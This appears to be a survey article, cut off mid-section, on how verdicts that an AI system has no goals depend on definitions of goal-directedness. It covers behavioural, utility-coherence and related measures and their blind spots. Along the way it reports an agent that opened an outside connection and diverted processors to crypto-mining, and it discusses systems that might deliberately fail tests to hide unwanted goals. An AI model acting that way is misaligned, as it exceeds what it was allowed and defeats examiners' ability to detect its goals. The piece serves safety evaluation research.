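# How a verdict that an AI system has no goals depends on the definition of a goal

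## Why a claim that a system has no goals needs a definition of a goal

Goal-directedness is the property of acting to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long ascribed goals to people and animals to explain and predict what they do. In artificial intelligence (AI), goal-directedness has become a safety concern because the worst accidents that researchers describe involve a capable system pursuing a goal nobody intended. One response is to build systems without goals. Anyone who claims that a system has no goals needs to define "goal", because researchers define the word in at least four ways, and a system can have a goal under one definition but none under another.

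### Non-agentic predictors

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A non-agentic predictor is a trained network that outputs probabilities of statements rather than choosing actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the case for building one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They trace the danger of agents to three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning what a system is able to do in the world. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system with goals is likely to do both. They argue that removing one of the three ingredients would remove most of the danger of losing control. They would keep the intelligence and use it to speed up science, check the actions AI agents propose before they are carried out, and help researchers build more capable systems safely.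 Checking actions depends heavily on the absence of goals, because a checker with a stake in the outcome could bias its estimates of harm.

The Scientist AI is a design of this kind from LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output is 0.05. Before training, the designers sort the data into facts, such as measurements and mathematical proofs, and records of what somebody said. If a thousand web pages say the Earth is flat, the network then learns about the people who wrote them and need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape. Ordinary program code around the Predictor withholds an answer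 when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

In this field, saying that a system has a goal doesn't imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* compares it to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. People use this shorthand for a mechanism because it helps them predict behaviour.

### How a predictor might acquire goals

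Developers don't write a goal into a network that learns only to predict, just as they don't write the rest of its behaviour. They adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data, and must find out afterwards what it has learned.

Training data are one possible source of goals. Language models first learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, points out that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate. A network that predicts such text well has learned patterns in how people pursue their aims. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes this stage as planting a seed, which reinforcement learning then grows. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. LawZero calls the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed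 behaviour that the designers did not specify. In its most striking example, researchers at the company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. That system was already an agent, so the case is evidence that unspecified aims arise in practice, but only weak evidence about predictors.

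A system trained to predict events may also learn to influence them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who must forecast the result, and who can guarantee a correct forecast by predicting defeat and then playing to lose. Similarly, if developers scored a predictor by how its published forecasts turned out, training would favour forecasts that help to make themselves true, even though no one had asked for influence over events. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a system that maximised its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable, which is a slower version of the same problem. The Scientist AI's designers respond by requiring consequence invariance, which means that training must never select a predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. The training signal may depend on a fixed set of data but not on anything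 that happens after the system gives an answer.

This requirement removes a reason for goals to arise, but they could still arise by accident. In the formal safety argument of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the objection that a network might contain an inner optimiser, a process that pursues an aim the training never rewarded. They reply that dangerous cases would be extremely rare. They also write that implicit agency may be undetectable in a system's outputs, so reading its answers may not settle whether it has goals. A developer with a finished network therefore has good reason to examine the network itself, and must first decide what would count as a goal.

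### Operational definitions and blind spots

Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. Most people would accept this as the meaning of the term, but it doesn't specify what an examiner should measure to determine whether a network, which consists of numbers, prefers anything. That requires an operational definition, which specifies the test or measurement that decides whether a concept applies.

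Suppose a school wants to keep ill children at home and adopts an operational definition of illness, under which a child is ill if their temperature is 38 °C or higher. A teacher can apply this rule at the door with a thermometer, but it can fail in two ways. If the thermometer reads 1.5 °C too low, the teacher may admit a child with a fever, and the school should buy a better thermometer. The teacher will also admit a child who has a stomach infection but no fever, and that child can infect classmates. In this second case the thermometer correctly reads 37 °C, so a better one would not help. Checking the child with several thermometers from different manufacturers would not help either, though their agreement might reassure a parent.

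A check is a concrete test for goal-directedness, built on an operational definition. It may work badly because it uses too few trials or a faulty instrument, and more care will improve it. But if the definition is too narrow, even a perfect check will miss the kinds of goal-directedness that fall outside it, which are the definition's blind spots. A no-goals verdict is the conclusion, drawn from one or more checks, that a system is not goal-directed, and it has the blind spots of the definitions those checks use.

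Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can easily resolve the ambiguities in the concept (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025). *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a new definition of an agent and sets it beside seven earlier characterisations, which range from 1950s cybernetics to the idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past.

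### Four definitions and the vocabulary they need

Four operational definitions matter most in deciding whether a trained network has goals. Under the behavioural definition, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal predicts what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a numerical measure. Under the utility-coherence definition, a system has goals to the extent that its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rankings in language models by making them choose between pairs of described situations. Under the internal-search definition, a system has a goal if it internally searches among options and scores them by an objective it represents. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal-intervention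 definition, a system has a goal if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts.

Stating these exactly requires some technical terms, and a toy example from MacDermott and colleagues introduces most of them. A mouse in the middle of a row of squares sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse then moves left or right.

The mouse's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. A policy can involve chance. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese eight times in ten. For each position of the cheese, its policy then gives a probability distribution over actions, which lists the available actions with probabilities that add up to one. When the cheese is on the left, the probability is 0.8 for going left and 0.2 for going right. A language model's policy has the same form, but its actions are all the words or word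 fragments it could produce next.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. One candidate for the mouse assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Under that function, the mouse averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per trial, while a mouse that moved at random would average zero. The function is an observer's hypothesis about the mouse, and the calculation works even if nothing in the mouse's head corresponds to it.

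A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the mouse's case, one arrow runs from the position of the cheese to the mouse's movement, and arrows run from both of these to whether the mouse eats. The arrows represent claims about what would happen under an intervention, in which an experimenter sets a variable from outside and observes what changes. Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit everything seen so far. For example, if the cheese has always been on the left, an experimenter can move it to the right to test whether the mouse heads for cheese or always turns left, which an onlooker could not tell by watching.

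Some tests examine a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from those activations. For example, Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square, and their probes recovered a rough map of the locations of the model and the goal from its activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information by intervening inside the network. The researcher runs the network on two different inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

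### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One sound positive test is enough to show that a system has a goal, even if many other tests come out negative. Under a careless definition of a goal, though, nearly any system would pass. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if an observer may invent any utility function, including one that rewards exactly the actions the system took, then every system with a fixed response to each input counts as perfectly goal-directed. A sound test needs a definition that rules out such empty successes.

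Finding one goal that matters for safety is enough to show that a system has a goal, but showing that it has no goals requires ruling out every such goal in every situation in which people will use the system. No one can test for each goal separately, so an examiner tests for some and reasons about the rest. Which goals the examiner thinks to test for depends on the definition in use, and that definition may exclude some goals that matter for safety.

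An experiment by Arghal and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. In one version of their grid, the language model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal square. In another, they removed the door but left the key, which no longer had a use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so a test of success at the assigned task would have found almost nothing odd. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers saw this pull because they had thought to put a key there. It may not be a goal, since a habit learned from text about keys and doors would look much the same.

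MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same limitation. It scores a policy with respect to variables that the examiner chooses, so the score can be misleadingly low if the system steers strongly towards something the examiner did not think to include. They warn against treating a lack of evidence for goal-directedness as evidence that a system is not goal-directed.

Negative results also have more possible explanations than positive ones. A system that never reaches a target may not have it as a goal, or may be bad at reaching it. Arghal and colleagues list confusing these two cases among the basic problems of judging by behaviour. A more serious problem is that a system with an unwanted goal might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, because doing so serves that goal. An examiner can reduce the first problem by using easier tasks, but the second calls for different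 evidence, either from inside the network or from testing the system in changed circumstances.

A developer who wants to rule out goals will therefore run several checks and be reassured when they agree. How much reassurance is justified depends partly on whether the four definitions pick out different systems in practice or nearly the same ones. It also depends on whether checks that share a definition tend to be wrong about the same systems, because five clean results would then be little more evidence than one.

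## Goals as patterns that predict behaviour

Under the behavioural definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour can be predicted from that goal. This definition rests on Dennett's distinction between several strategies for predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's construction and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what its beliefs and desires would lead it to do. Dennett holds that an observer is justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, even if the observer hasn't found anything inside the system that corresponds to a goal.

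An examiner can apply this definition to a network without understanding its internal workings. A no-goals verdict then means that supposing the system wants something doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour better. Testing that verdict requires a way to measure improvement in prediction and a rival explanation for comparison.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. Their observer has a record of a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A device explanation states directly which output follows which input. An agent explanation names something the system tries to maximise and derives the outputs from that. Each family assigns some probability to the recorded behaviour, averaged over all the explanations in the family. If the observer starts by thinking the two families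 equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent family, and D is its probability under the device family.

Simpler explanations start with more weight, which is why people describe some things as agents and not others. Newton's laws predict the curve of a falling stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays well even without the program's look-ahead search. A mechanical description of the network would be a vast list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. So a system can have a goal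 under this definition even if it only reacts to the current position.

The researchers tried the calculation on a marker moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family contained four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. The device family contained rules that chose the next move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. When the marker went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured the agent family by odds of about 940 to 1. It also favoured the agent family when the marker took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, because even an inefficient path to such a remote spot would be unlikely to occur by chance. It classified running in circles and turning at walls as device behaviour. A random walk fitted neither family well, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.92 that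 it came from a device.

In one run, the marker set off towards one balloon and then changed course for the green one. The agent family won easily if it included agents that occasionally change their goal, but the device family would have won on the same moves if those agents had been left out. A verdict from this method therefore depends on which goals the observer lists, which is why the paper's subtitle calls it a relative definition of agency.

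### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replaced the device family with a simpler baseline, random choice. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a utility function predicts a policy than random guessing does.

A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system may pursue a goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a policy could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form:

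π_β(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, s))

This is the probability of choosing action a after observing s, where U is the action's expected utility and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The formula describes a soft-optimal policy, which favours better actions without always choosing the best. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the policy is random, and as β grows, the policy gets closer to always choosing the best action. Negative values favour the worst actions. When there are several decisions, U is replaced by a value that also includes the utility expected later, which an algorithm computes backwards from the last step.

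MEG is the score of whichever soft-optimal policy best predicts the real one:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π means the average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm is higher when the model gives higher probability to the actions taken, and the second subtracts the score for guessing at random.

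One example is the mouse that goes towards the cheese eight times in ten. With utility +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, a soft-optimal mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). That equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2. The model's average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives an average log probability of ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

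A mouse that avoided the cheese eight times in ten would also score 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and they note that anyone who dislikes it can add a minus sign to such scores. Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. Its maximum rises with the number of decisions and the number of actions, so a score of 20 could be high in one task and low in another.

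Examiners often won't know which utility function to test. They may suspect that a system for recommending content is trying to influence its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. They can then choose target variables, such as the users' preferences, and take the highest MEG over a whole class of utility functions of those variables. The algorithm represents the utility function as a small neural network and adjusts it step by step to improve the prediction. It may stop before finding the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest MEG. A high lower bound is good evidence of a goal, but a low one is weak evidence against a goal, since a better search might have found a function that predicted the behaviour well.

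MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Examiners therefore don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a distant goal.

### The CliffWorld experiments

CliffWorld is a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right. Most of the top row is a cliff, and a wind sometimes pushes the agent one square up towards it. Each step in the goal square earns +10, each step on the cliff −10 and each step elsewhere −1. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for this reward (known utility) and for the best utility function over the grid's squares that their search could find (unknown utility).

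One experiment mixed random moves into a good policy. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, known-utility MEG, which tests only the designers' reward, fell from 2.4 to almost zero. Unknown-utility MEG, which searches more widely, fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Both measures thus respond to loss of purpose, but at 10% random moves, an examiner who used only the first would have found less than a tenth of the goal-directedness found with the second.

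Another experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Known-utility MEG roughly halved, though not steadily. Larger goals are easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate steering. Unknown-utility MEG hardly changed. Even with four goal squares, the agent kept heading for the nearest ones, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path very well. The search did not always find the best function. In the first row it reached only 34.3, although the designers' reward scored 37.8 and the best function should predict at least as well as that reward.

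### Near-optimal for many goals

MEG requires a utility function, or a search for one, and the search may take too much computation in large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure meant to take less computation. They call a policy goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give rewards in only a few situations. A system that does well when rewards are rare usually has to look several steps ahead.

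Xu and Rivera's method begins with recipes for generating policies. The least goal-directed recipe picks actions at random. A more goal-directed one assigns random rewards everywhere and finds a near-optimal policy for them, and the most goal-directed one does the same with rewards in only a few places. A policy's score is its probability under a more goal-directed recipe divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two recipes. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed recipe, the score is p / (1 − p). For example, p = 0.9 gives a score of 9, and p = 0.5, which means both recipes are equally likely, gives a score of 1.

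In toy worlds with ten states and four actions, classifiers could distinguish optimal policies from random ones, mainly because random policies more often got stuck in one state. They couldn't reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards everywhere. In a simulated taxi game, the researchers took trained policies and randomly replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi where it was. They had expected near-optimal policies to stay in valuable states, but the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, probably because it had learned a surface feature of the training examples.

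Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. In some versions the training signal came from every word fragment in a text, and in others from a single random fragment. A classifier could tell these versions apart using the models' activations, even on models fine-tuned on different problems, so sparse training leaves a detectable trace. Inferring a goal from that trace depends on an analogy between sparse training signals and sparse rewards. The researchers found little support for that inference in the toy worlds, where they could test the sparse recipe directly.

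### Willingness and ability

These measures have trouble with systems that try and fail. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese badly and still move almost at random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

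goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. Towers of random blocks average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, even if a better model could build towers of 19 cm.

It is hard to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues did this by splitting tasks into parts. In the tower task, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors and simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally carefully in the full task. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, building those towers despite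 random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which is close to today's best. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

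Long conversations can also make language models perform worse. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models usually did better than when they tackled the whole task without this guidance, so conversation length did not fully explain their weaker performance on the whole task. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance only somewhat.

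This method separates willingness from ability better than MEG does, but it measures only willingness to pursue the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures too little may be pursuing that aim instead. A model with a low score could therefore still have strong goals of another kind. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that held back equally on both would get a high score, because it would appear to be using all of its limited ability.

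### Counterexamples and replies

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such definitions give odd results in simple cases. In the first, they remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse does as well as an ideal cheese-seeker. In the second, they replace the mouse with a stone, which can do no better than stay still. In the third, they replace the cheese with a black hole, and whichever way the mouse goes, it falls in.

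MacDermott and colleagues can reply with their proof that MEG is zero for any utility function the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it doesn't count against MEG, because zero is the correct score for behaviour that contains no evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the black hole, where they think the result depends on how the mouse's choices are modelled. Yet if every policy gives the same expected utility, the only soft-optimal policy is the random one, so MEG is zero however the choices are modelled. With Everitt and colleagues' measure, the stone's full abilities achieve no more than random choice, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

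The problem of granularity is harder to solve. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or the cheese right now but not tomorrow. Adding a condition to the description of a goal often makes no difference to how well it fits what the mouse has done so far. In CliffWorld, for example, "reach any of the four squares" and "reach the nearest squares" both fit the agent's path. An examiner can separate two such descriptions by creating a situation where they would lead to different actions, such as by blocking the nearest squares, but can always think of more descriptions to separate. This matters little for a verdict that a system has no goals, because a system that pursues any of these versions has a goal, but it matters much more to an examiner who has found a goal and wants to know whether it is dangerous.

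Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each of which bases its decisions on what it sees the other do. MEG treats the rest of the world as a fixed background, which fails when each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows very quickly with the number of possible decisions. The same difficulty would arise for a system that deals with many people.

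From these cases, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score only describes how well a particular model fits a system. Followers of Dennett could accept much of this, since they already ascribe goals according to what helps an observer predict behaviour. But then an examiner who reports that a system has no goals has to list the goals and variables they tried, just as a drug test report lists the drugs the test can detect.

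### Blind spots of the behavioural definition

MEG covers only the variables an examiner chooses. Examiners who recorded only the weather and election results would miss a predictor that skewed its forecasts to push up the price of a metal. Adding the system's outputs to the variables doesn't help, because a utility function could then reward whatever the system did. MacDermott and colleagues give this as the reason not to score a language model on the text it writes. Recording an outcome as yes or no can also give a different score from recording it on a detailed scale.

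A test can also miss a system's goals if the system has no influence during the test. Developers often test a predictor on stored questions, where its answers change nothing. Its MEG towards any event in the world is then zero, by the same theorem that applied to the missing cheese, whatever the network would do once people acted on its answers. A low score can count as evidence against goals only if the test lets the system's outputs have effects, at least in a simulation.

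A lack of ability can also hide goals, since β only partly allows for clumsiness. Arghal and colleagues therefore gave their language model standard capability tests before judging its behaviour. This works for goals the examiner already has in mind, but not for an unknown goal that becomes visible only in a later, more capable version of the system.

The most serious blind spot is that MEG describes how well a utility function predicts behaviour only in the situations where the examiner measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may lead them to different parts of the environment. A utility function may also predict well only because it happens to match the system's real goal during the test.

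Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer can predict a system's behaviour in new conditions from its past behaviour. They generously assumed that the system is an agent, that the observer knows what it maximises, and that it has correctly learned the effects of its actions in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and a patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues constructed two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observable in training. Under the first, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the second, treatment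 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with the first model would keep choosing treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0, although both maximise the patient's chance of recovery and an observer could not distinguish them by their behaviour in training.

Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after such a change. It helps if the new condition was already common in training, and if the observer has seen the system in several environments. But if the system learns only that something about a variable has changed, and the observer doesn't know how it changed, no record of past behaviour rules out any decision.

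Bellot and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that the observer knows the goal. For example, an AI might have learned to pursue its own idea of health, which usually matches the measured one. If the observer can assume a close match, past behaviour still gives some information about what the AI will prefer, though less than if the goal were known. Without any assumption about the match, it gives none. The researchers take their results as a reason to design or infer a system's internal model of the world, since its behaviour alone may not determine that model.

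## Goals as consistent preferences

The utility-coherence definition comes from the theory of choice that economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. To apply it, an examiner offers the system many choices and checks whether one consistent ranking of outcomes could account for its answers. A no-goals verdict means that no ranking fits the system's choices much better than it would fit random answers.

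### The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions

In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions that make preferences consistent. Their theory covers lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability, as well as certain outcomes. For a traveller who might win a train ticket to Oslo, Rome or Paris, the conditions are:

- Completeness: given any two options, the traveller prefers one or is indifferent between them.
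- Transitivity: if the traveller prefers Oslo to Rome and Rome to Paris, they also prefer Oslo to Paris.
- Continuity: if Rome comes between Oslo and Paris in the ranking, some lottery between Oslo and Paris is exactly as good as Rome.
- Independence: if the traveller prefers Oslo to Rome, they also prefer a 50% chance of Oslo to a 50% chance of Rome, provided that the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases.

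Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a utility function U. The utility of a lottery L is then:

U(L) = Σ p(o) × U(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, and the traveller prefers whichever lottery has the higher total. The proof also shows how to measure U. If we set Oslo's utility to 1 and Paris's to 0, and the traveller finds Rome exactly as good as a 60% chance of Oslo and a 40% chance of Paris, then Rome's utility is 0.6. The traveller should therefore prefer Rome to a coin toss between the other two cities, which has a total of only 0.5. These three utilities are enough to predict the traveller's choices among the infinitely many lotteries over the three cities.

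The theorem puts no limit on what the traveller may want, and it doesn't require the traveller to calculate anything.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitivity is that breaking it costs money. Suppose the traveller prefers Oslo to Rome, Rome to Paris, and Paris to Oslo, and will pay €1 to exchange any ticket for one they prefer. They start with a ticket to Paris. A dealer swaps it for Rome, then Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Paris, and collects €1 each time. The traveller now has the original ticket and €3 less, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

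A traveller who foresees all three swaps can avoid the loss by refusing the first. Another might enjoy swapping tickets, and so would have paid the €3 for that enjoyment. The argument therefore assumes that ending with the Paris ticket is the same outcome as starting with it, apart from the lost money. Under that assumption, it gives a reason to expect consistency from capable systems that care about tickets and money, since inconsistent ones would waste what they care about.

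### Coherence in language models

Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models, the newest from late 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two of these, labelled A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter. They asked about each pair ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter regardless of which outcome it labels. If a model chose an outcome in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for it.

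The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them and fitted a utility model to the answers. This model gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of preferring x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%.

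Mazeika and colleagues scored coherence by how often the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in pairs left out of the fitting. GPT-4o scored 92.0%. A program that answered at random scored 50.3%, which shows that the method doesn't find a ranking in every set of answers.

Coherence rose with general ability, which the researchers measured with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (correlation 0.76). More capable models gave more decisive answers, and their preferences less often formed the cycles that make a money pump possible. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

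The researchers also tested the formula for lotteries by comparing a model's utility for a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its possible results. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This held even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, such as when a party wins an election but any of several candidates could be the winner.

Another experiment tested whether models valued some situations for what they lead to. In one scenario, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. In more capable models, the utilities of working hard and not working hard more closely matched the value of their likely results. The match was poor when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely. The models' preferences had some of the structure that planning needs, although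 a model could learn from text that hard work is good without planning.

### Framing and instability

Critics pointed out that the order of the options sometimes affected the answers more than the content of the options did. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever was labeled A. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model may answer this way when it is indifferent but has to choose. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate, as expected if this explanation is right.

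The researchers then varied the questions without changing their meaning, by translating them into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the request, changing the labels and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these versions.

Changes that made the trade-off clearer had a larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran the released code with the original wording got a ratio of about 6 to 1. When the critic reworded each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved, the ratio fell to 1.7 to 1. The ratio between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the apparent difference in value disappeared.

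The critic suggested that the models had been judging which piece of news was better. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria is less clearly good than the same news from Nigeria, because it suggests that malaria has started spreading in the United States. A model could prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more. Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare the states of the world that such news implies, and that stating the deaths changes which states are being compared. Mazeika added that the experiment concerned terminal illness, which is common everywhere, so the news would not suggest an outbreak. But Mazeika accepted that the models have no single utility function, and reported that the ratios came much closer to 1 when the models could reason before answering.

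The experiments therefore support the claim that a system ranks options consistently when the questions are worded one way, but they give much weaker support for the sizes of the utilities. Because a system can be consistent under each wording and still rank options differently from one wording to another, an examiner who uses this definition has to decide how many wordings a ranking must hold across.

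It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A predictor that has learned how people choose could pass a coherence test by predicting a consistent person's answers, so passing is weak evidence that the network itself has goals. Whether models act on the preferences they state is a separate question.

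### The triviality objection

The theorem may also be too easy to satisfy. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued that consistency alone can't show that a system has goals. A reply by another writer, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
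2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. Therefore, the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it is goal-directed.

The first premise follows from a simple construction. Take any policy, and let h be a complete history of what the system observed and did. Then define:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise

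The policy always earns 1, the maximum. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises the utility function that rewards twitching. The traveller with circular preferences also avoids criticism, because a utility function can give its highest value to the history in which they pay for three swaps and end up with the ticket to Paris.

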